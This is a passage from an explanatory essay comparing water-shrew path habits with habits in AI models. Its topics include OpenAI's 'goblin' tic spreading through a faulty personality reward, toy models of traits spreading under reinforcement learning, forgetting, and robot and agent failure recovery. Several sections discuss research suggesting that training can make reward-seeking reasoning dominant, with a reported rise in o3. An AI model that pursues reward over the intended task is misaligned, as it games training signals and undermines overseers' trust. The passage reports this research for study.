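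The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its hidden instructions called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor and included the line "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

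The instructions did not mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in training samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them.

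OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding Nerdy conversations. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to limit these mentions. It also published a command that users can run to remove the instruction.

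### Three ways a tic can last

Three different things happened here, and each would need its own test. It would be a mistake to treat them together as a response that outlasted its reward.

The drop in March shows dependence on the cue. Retiring a personality removes a set of instructions from the conversation without changing the model's weights, so this was a removal test like Lorenz's. Most of the response disappeared with the cue. If the people who had used Nerdy moved to other personalities, and those mentioned goblins at their usual rate, total mentions should have dropped by about two-thirds. The drop isn't evidence of extinction, because extinction requires further training.

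The goblins spread to ordinary conversations within one model. Log-odds may explain why they increased there in step with the goblins in Nerdy answers. Suppose training adds the same amount to θ with and without the Nerdy instructions, enough to triple the odds. A word that appeared in 1 percent of Nerdy answers then appears in about 2.9 percent, and one that appeared in 0.01 percent of other answers appears in 0.03 percent. For rare words, an equal shift in log-odds produces nearly equal proportional growth, which is what OpenAI saw. If this explanation is right, the network hardly distinguished the two settings when it learned the tic, much as Walther's robot at first treated white light like red.

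The evidence for spread is indirect. The two rates rose together while a reward that favoured the creatures was in use, but OpenAI does not report a training run without that reward. Another reward that favoured whimsy might have contributed. OpenAI says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests transfer.

A tic can persist after its reward has ended if it passes from one model to another. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it to reproduce another model's answers. If a reward has made goblins common in those answers, the next model learns to mention them by imitation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

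However, it is uncertain how much carry-over contributed to GPT-5.5's goblins. A model may have trained on a personality even if it never launched with it. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on the model directly. The rise therefore can't show that the habit survived without a reward.

A clean test would start from a copy of the model that already has the tic. The tester would remove the Nerdy reward, filter the creatures out of the data and continue the reinforcement learning, while a second copy continued with the reward in place. If the remaining rewards don't depend on whether an answer mentions goblins, the policy-gradient result implies that training won't change their frequency on average, so they should persist. Removing the faulty reward would stop the tic from growing but wouldn't eliminate it. Eliminating it requires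 something that favours goblin-free answers, such as a penalty, clean examples to imitate, or a drift penalty tied to a reference model without the tic.

### Why a trait spreads

A habit like this one can be treated as a trait, something that is either present or absent in each of a model's attempts. *Physics of RL*, a toy model published online, starts from the expected reward on one kind of task:

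expected reward = p × (average reward with the trait) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it)

If *p* depends on a single number θ as before, the gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two averages. This is the earlier policy-gradient formula with a trait in place of an action. Biologists use a similar equation to describe how an advantageous gene spreads.

The toy model then lets an update on one task also shift θ on the others, by an amount that depends on how well the trait transfers. The goblin trait had an advantage in Nerdy training and presumably almost no disadvantage elsewhere, so training on other tasks would have done little to reverse whatever spilled over.

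*Physics of RL* is mainly about a more worrying trait, reasoning about how to obtain the reward. Such reasoning can help on many tasks, whereas a trick for one task is often useless on the next. Training on more kinds of task therefore reinforces the general trait more often, and *Physics of RL* proposes that this makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, a model that rarely reasons about reward at the start needs a larger variety of tasks before the trait becomes dominant.

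The starting rate matters because p(1 − p) is as small at 1 percent as at 99 percent, so a rare trait grows as slowly as an entrenched one declines. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this as "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a model's tendencies at the start of reinforcement learning help determine which ones dominate by the end.

These are simulations of equations, and *Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. It represents a trait with one number, sorts every attempt into one of two classes, and assumes that transfers between tasks add up. One reader objected that it leaves out how hard each skill is to acquire.

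*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models.

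The framework is meant to explain changes like the rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3. It would be especially useful for a case like the goblins if developers could use it during training to identify which reward was increasing a trait. OpenAI had to identify the reward after several models had shipped.

### When other training erases the response

A response can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its own reward. Neural networks often lose an old skill quickly when they train on something new, because the new training changes weights that the old skill relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is how Walther's robot with the small memory permanently lost its left turns.

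Forgetting is easy to mistake for extinction. A policy may stop making a response because the tester withdrew the reward, which is extinction, or because further training damaged the response along with much else, which is forgetting. To tell them apart, the tester can train a control copy for just as long on the same new material while still giving it the old reward whenever it makes the response. The tester can also check unrelated skills, which only forgetting should affect.

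*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measures the effect in robot policies that learned from demonstrations, with ten tasks per set, one task at a time. For each task, the researchers compared the success rate just after training on it with the rates after training on each later task. The table gives the average drop in success rate in percentage points, and a negative number means performance on the old tasks improved.

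| Policy and set of tasks | New task only | Penalty for changing important weights | Some old examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 70 | 61 | −1 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 56 | 54 | −7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 75 | 77 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 76 | 73 | 8 |

The title is accurate only for the last column. Without old examples, both policies forgot most of what they had learned, and a well-known method that protects important weights barely helped. The new finding is how few old examples the large policies need. When the researchers kept 2 percent of each earlier task's data, the large policies lost about 10 to 20 points on average, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 0.2 percent, all of the policies lost nearly everything they had learned on the earlier tasks.

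The researchers credit pretraining on large collections of images, text and robot recordings. A comparison between versions of π0 partly supports this. With small amounts of old data, the pretrained version forgot less than an identical network that had started from random weights. With 20 percent of the old data, the version without pretraining didn't forget either, but its average success rate was only 66 percent, compared with 86 percent for the pretrained version, so it had less to forget.

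Mixing in old examples during later training preserves whatever behavior they taught. If a robot arm learned from demonstrations to reach for a fixed place on the table, replaying them would preserve that shortcut as well as the grasp. Goblin-filled answers in a later model's fine-tuning data similarly preserve a habit, but by passing it to a new network.

A few steps of fine-tuning on an old task restored even the skills that seemed lost, so a success rate of zero does not show that the response is gone from the network. Animal researchers have long measured how much of a lost response remains by retraining the animal and comparing how fast it relearns with how fast a beginner learns. The same comparison would work for a model whose tic has apparently disappeared. Developers could briefly reward the tic again in a copy they don't intend to release and count the updates until it comes back.

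## Where the comparison with the shrew fails

A shrew that jumps at a missing stone and a robot arm that closes on air make much the same mistake, but they differ most in what they do next. Lorenz's shrews explored the bare spot after their second fall, so failure changed their behaviour within moments. A policy with frozen weights can change its behaviour only if its input changes. When the tester resets the scene, no trace of the failure remains, so the policy starts the next episode exactly as it started the last.

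Shrews can also learn to ignore a false cue over a longer period. In *No Taming the Shrew*, the biologist Kenneth Catania describes giving silicone model fish to American water shrews. The animals carried the models home, chewed them uselessly and stored them beside real food, but most eventually stopped being fooled.

### After a failed grasp

A robot policy can sometimes correct itself within an episode, because a failed grasp usually leaves something visible, such as an empty gripper or an object on its side. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted such recoveries on a cheap real arm. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then ran each policy 20 times per task.

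| Policy | Chances to recover | Recoveries | Failed trials in which it carried on as if a step had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26 | 8 | 46% |
| Wall-X | 39 | 8 | 62% |
| SmolVLA | 31 | 1 | 70% |
| ACT | 31 | 2 | 98% |

π0.5 and Wall-X together recovered from 16 of 65 failures, compared with 3 of 62 for the other two. Some of these recoveries may have been luck. The arm's motors are imprecise, so a policy that simply repeats a grasp will sometimes succeed the second time.

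In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in simulation. They collected 2,178 scenes that resulted from policies' mistakes and had six policies continue from there. In one recorded failure, the arm missed a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 39 to 57 percent of scenes, depending on the set of tasks, when the mistake had left the scene almost unchanged and the arm only had to try again. It succeeded in at most 9 percent when it first had to clear something out of the way. The same policy completes about 97 percent of the ordinary tasks. Recovery also became less common as action chunks grew from 4 movements to 32. This effect of chunk length was more consistent than the one *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found when objects moved during a task.

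Training on 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery raised OpenVLA-OFT's average from 20.8 to 25.4 percent and GR00T N1.5's from 17.8 to 21.2 percent. It hardly affected success on ordinary tasks, although policies make mistakes there too. Giving the policies an earlier view of the scene as an additional input raised OpenVLA-OFT's average from 20.8 to 26.8 percent, but GR00T N1.5's only from 17.8 to 18.9 percent.

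Each trial in this test began after the mistake, so a policy without memory faced an odd starting position. The results show how well it coped with that position, not whether it detected that something had gone wrong.

Some controllers do respond to the failure itself. In *VLCP* (2026), a model writes short programs that move the arm and rewrites them during the episode. The model recovered in 15 of the 55 episodes that included a failed grasp. In one, the new program came with a remark that the gripper had closed too high, and the hand then went lower. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that wrote down that it had not secured an object, reopened its gripper and tried again. Without this memory, the robot could stay stuck until time ran out.

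### Agents that call software tools

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to search for a flight. The program that runs the agent normally adds each call and its result to a transcript, so a failed call is still in the input when the model chooses its next one.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this record makes a model less likely to repeat the mistake. For a failed call *a*, an error message *o* and the earlier context *C*, the measure is:

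change = log π(a | C, followed by a and o) − log π(a | C)

If the model learns from the error, the change should be negative. It was positive in all six small models tested (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), averaging about 1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, and 83 percent of it came from the call's text being in the transcript, where the model could copy it. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the increase.

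Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, so they were not errors the models had produced themselves. The copying effect was also weaker in larger models.

Deleting the failed attempt from the context and starting again produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving it in. A model that always gives its most probable output will give the same output whenever the context is the same. Lorenz's shrews similarly returned to known ground and rushed at the same spot again, but unlike a model whose failed attempt has been deleted, they kept some trace of the first fall.

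Larger models seldom get stuck repeating the same action. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call went wrong, but the models then made three or more identical calls in a row in less than 2 percent of trials.

The models reacted to the fault more often when the tool reported an error than when it returned a plausible but wrong value. Their next message treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with a reported error and 58.8 percent of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked, so part of the reaction to wrong values may be general caution. An instruction to check every result made no difference to how often two of the models caught wrong values.

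The failure of Lorenz's shrews was easier to detect than a wrong number would be, because a hard landing, like an error message, signals that something has gone wrong. A fairer comparison would need a shrew that landed softly in the wrong place.

Three of Kraishan's models reason before they answer, and each was paired with a version from the same family that does not. The reasoning versions flagged problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered no more often. Changing course was not always the right response, because each fault occurred only once. After a timeout, for example, calling the same tool again would usually work. Kraishan's models are also older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

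### Practised movements and copied ones

Lorenz's shrews built their habit by repeating their own movements, whereas most robot policies learn by copying a person's movements. People recording demonstrations seldom reach for something that isn't there. *Recova* (2026) notes that most of the training data show successful runs from standard starting positions and give little guidance on restoring a scene after a failure.

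As with the missing pictures, training does not penalise behaviour in situations it never covers. If no recording shows the table without the cup, a policy that reaches for the cup's usual place is applying the network's rule to an input that nobody planned for. Engineers would call this a gap in the training data, whereas calling it a habit suggests that the policy had a better response available and that practice came to override it.

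The shrews had presumably never met a missing stone on that path either. But they had a general method for unfamiliar ground: they felt their way step by step, as they had before they knew the path and did again after the second fall. The objection is therefore strongest against policies that have no such fallback. It applies to the arm that grasped where the deleted salad dressing had stood, and to the arms that picked up ketchup when the instruction named mustard.

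Several results escape the objection, at least in part:

- π0.5 had an alternative, because the network still held information about a moved object's new position that often failed to guide the arm.
- Practice did suppress a better response in Ahmed and colleagues' image model, which almost stopped declining unsuitable images after further training on suitable ones alone.
- The Pong and CoinRun agents learned from the results of their own actions, as the shrews did, although their training never separated the right cue from the wrong one.
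- Walther's simulated robot kept turning left for a while even though its training data already covered the new situation.

### Could they have done better?

Lorenz claimed that his shrews could see and avoid a stone on unfamiliar ground, and that their habit therefore overrode a real ability. He gives some evidence that they could see. When he put them on a table outside their tank and showed them their nest-box, they recognised it by sight and headed for it, and when he moved it above them, they followed it with raised heads.

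A nest-box held in front of a slow-moving shrew is much easier to see than a stone on a path it is running along. Lorenz also writes that a badly frightened shrew will run fast through unfamiliar ground and bump into things. Shrews may therefore be able to avoid a stone only when moving slowly. If so, they had no better response available at the speed at which they leapt.

The equivalent evidence for a machine would be that the same policy can handle the changed scene once the practised response no longer interferes. π0.5 comes closest to providing it, because a repair that left its weights unchanged made it reach many more of the moved objects. Zhang and colleagues also pushed its movements directly towards targets that had moved more than 30 centimetres. This raised the reach rate from the repaired policy's 50 percent to 81 percent, so the arm could often reach distant targets even when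 the network's own signal was too weak to take it there.

Cutting the pathways revealed no such ability in π0, and the other four policies in that study could have failed in either way.

The language models Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.4 could usually recognise an unsuitable image when Miah and colleagues asked them to classify it. For the altered riddles, a good control would put the same facts in a question that doesn't resemble the riddle, to test whether a model can work out the cowboy's dates.

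The games offer weaker evidence because the agents that played well against the motionless opponent in Pong had trained against it from the start. We can infer little from their success about what the original agents could do.

### What a shrew gains by running blind

The most detailed research on water-shrew senses concerns the American water shrew, *Sorex palustris*, which belongs to a different genus from Lorenz's animals. It hunts mostly at night, when, as Catania notes, vision is of limited use. According to *Barrelettes without Barrels in the American Water Shrew*, it finds prey by touch and smell. It can smell under water by breathing air bubbles out onto an object and then back in.

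Water shrews react very quickly to touch, beginning an attack 20 milliseconds after moving water bends their whiskers. Vanderbilt University's *Water Shrews* reports that the shrew's cortex has two large areas for touch and smaller ones for sight and hearing.

But whiskers give little warning. An animal running at, say, one metre per second covers two centimetres in 20 milliseconds, and its whiskers don't reach much farther. This makes it plausible that, as Lorenz proposed, memory of a path lets a shrew run faster than touch alone could safely guide it. Lorenz thought that his animals arrived much sooner by their winding paths than they would have by feeling their way in a straight line. However, the experiments on American water shrews were about hunting and didn't measure how fast an animal ran on a familiar path. A small visual area in the brain also isn't a direct measure of eyesight.

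A robot policy saves no comparable time by going to a remembered place. π0.5 processes its camera images before every action chunk, whether or not the arm follows them. The shortcut also doesn't help much in familiar scenes, where π0.5 almost always reached the object even without its direct pathway. A remembered place could be useful if a camera failed, since *Let It Be Simple* found that some basic reaching still worked without images.

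Action chunks involve a trade-off closer to the shrew's. A longer chunk requires fewer rounds of computation, but Liu and colleagues found that it also made recovery from mistakes worse. A language model that remembers the answer to a riddle can save the time and cost of written reasoning, which is useful when the riddle is the familiar one.

### Passing a response to a successor

Young water shrews would inherit none of their parents' practice on a path, so each litter would have to learn its own paths, whether it grew up in the same tank or another. Some animals do pass on learned behaviour, and many young songbirds copy the songs of adults, but Lorenz reports no such learning from adults in his water shrews.

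A model's tic can reach its successor through training data, as the goblins may have done. Developers can also build a new model from an old one's weights, and the new model then starts with whatever the old one had learned or lost. For example, π0 stopped following named objects during its general robot training, so a policy built from it starts with that weakness.

Later policies can learn corrections in the same ways. *Recova* trains these policies on successful recoveries, and when the robot has no suitable way to recover, a person demonstrates one.

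It is harder to show that a response has outlasted its reward when a model can inherit the response from an earlier model. An experimenter can count how many times a rat has pressed the lever since its last pellet. But a successor model may show a tic from the start without ever having been rewarded for it, so the tester has no last reward to count from and would have to trace the tic through the training data of both models.

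### How strong is the evidence on each side?

Lorenz watched one litter in one tank and reported no counts. The machine experiments include hundreds of trials, deliberate changes to single cues and, in two cases, interventions inside the network. The evidence on what happens when an object moves is therefore far better for robot arms than for water shrews.

The large numbers of trials can mislead, though, because two hundred trials with one frozen network are like two hundred runs by one animal. They show precisely how that network behaves but provide little evidence about others. Zhang and colleagues tested six policies, fewer than Lorenz's eight shrews. Three of the six were also closely related, since they came from one company and shared the same underlying vision-language model.

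The evidence that shrews correct themselves faster than robots is also uneven. Lorenz's account of the exploration after the second fall is a single description. Köhler's maze experiments support it, since errors fell sharply within ten trials even when the barriers were in new places. The low recovery rates of robot policies were counted on both real and simulated arms, but most of those policies lacked memory. The comparison might be quite different for robots that record what they have tried.

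### Animal words for machines

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that AI researchers should borrow the methods of animal psychology, because that field has spent a century learning how to test subjects very unlike people. They warn against both underestimating and overestimating a subject's abilities. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward until researchers found that the container used to move it was distracting them. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner.

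They also give examples from AI. Language models can fail at sums because their software groups digits into tokens, which makes them look worse at arithmetic than they are. Image classifiers that rival people on ordinary photographs can fail after changes too small for a person to see, which suggests that the classifiers rely on superficial patterns.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, accept that human comparisons have been useful, but argue that researchers rely on them too heavily and that the assumptions behind them narrow the questions researchers ask. They counted computer science abstracts about large language models that had at least one sentence treating a system as if it were a person. The share rose from just over 40 percent in January 2023 to 48 percent in December 2024. They draw on earlier critics, including the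 computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who called such language pernicious in 1985, and Murray Shanahan, who has urged more precise technical terms for language models.

Their argument concerns human terms, and their measure would probably miss animal ones. It estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", so it would probably not flag a sentence about a robot's path habit. But animal terms often imply human ones. Lorenz's remark that the shrew "disbelieves its senses" describes the animal as a person with beliefs, and someone who applies the phrase to a robot attributes beliefs to the robot too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related error, the ELIZA effect, in which people read more understanding into a program than its mechanisms justify.

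Borrowing methods from animal studies is easier to justify than borrowing their vocabulary. Separating a landmark from a place, measuring a baseline and testing again on another day are useful with any subject, and a tester can do all three without deciding whether a machine has habits.

The word "habit" is worth keeping if it lets us predict something that "shortcut" does not. Both words imply that π0.5 relies on a feature that used to predict the right action, but "habit" also suggests that more practice in the same scenes would make the arm harder to redirect. Researchers could test this by training copies of π0.5 for different lengths of time on unchanged scenes, then moving the object. If the longer-trained copies returned to the old place more often, even though all the copies had performed equally well before the move, there would be some reason to call the response a habit.
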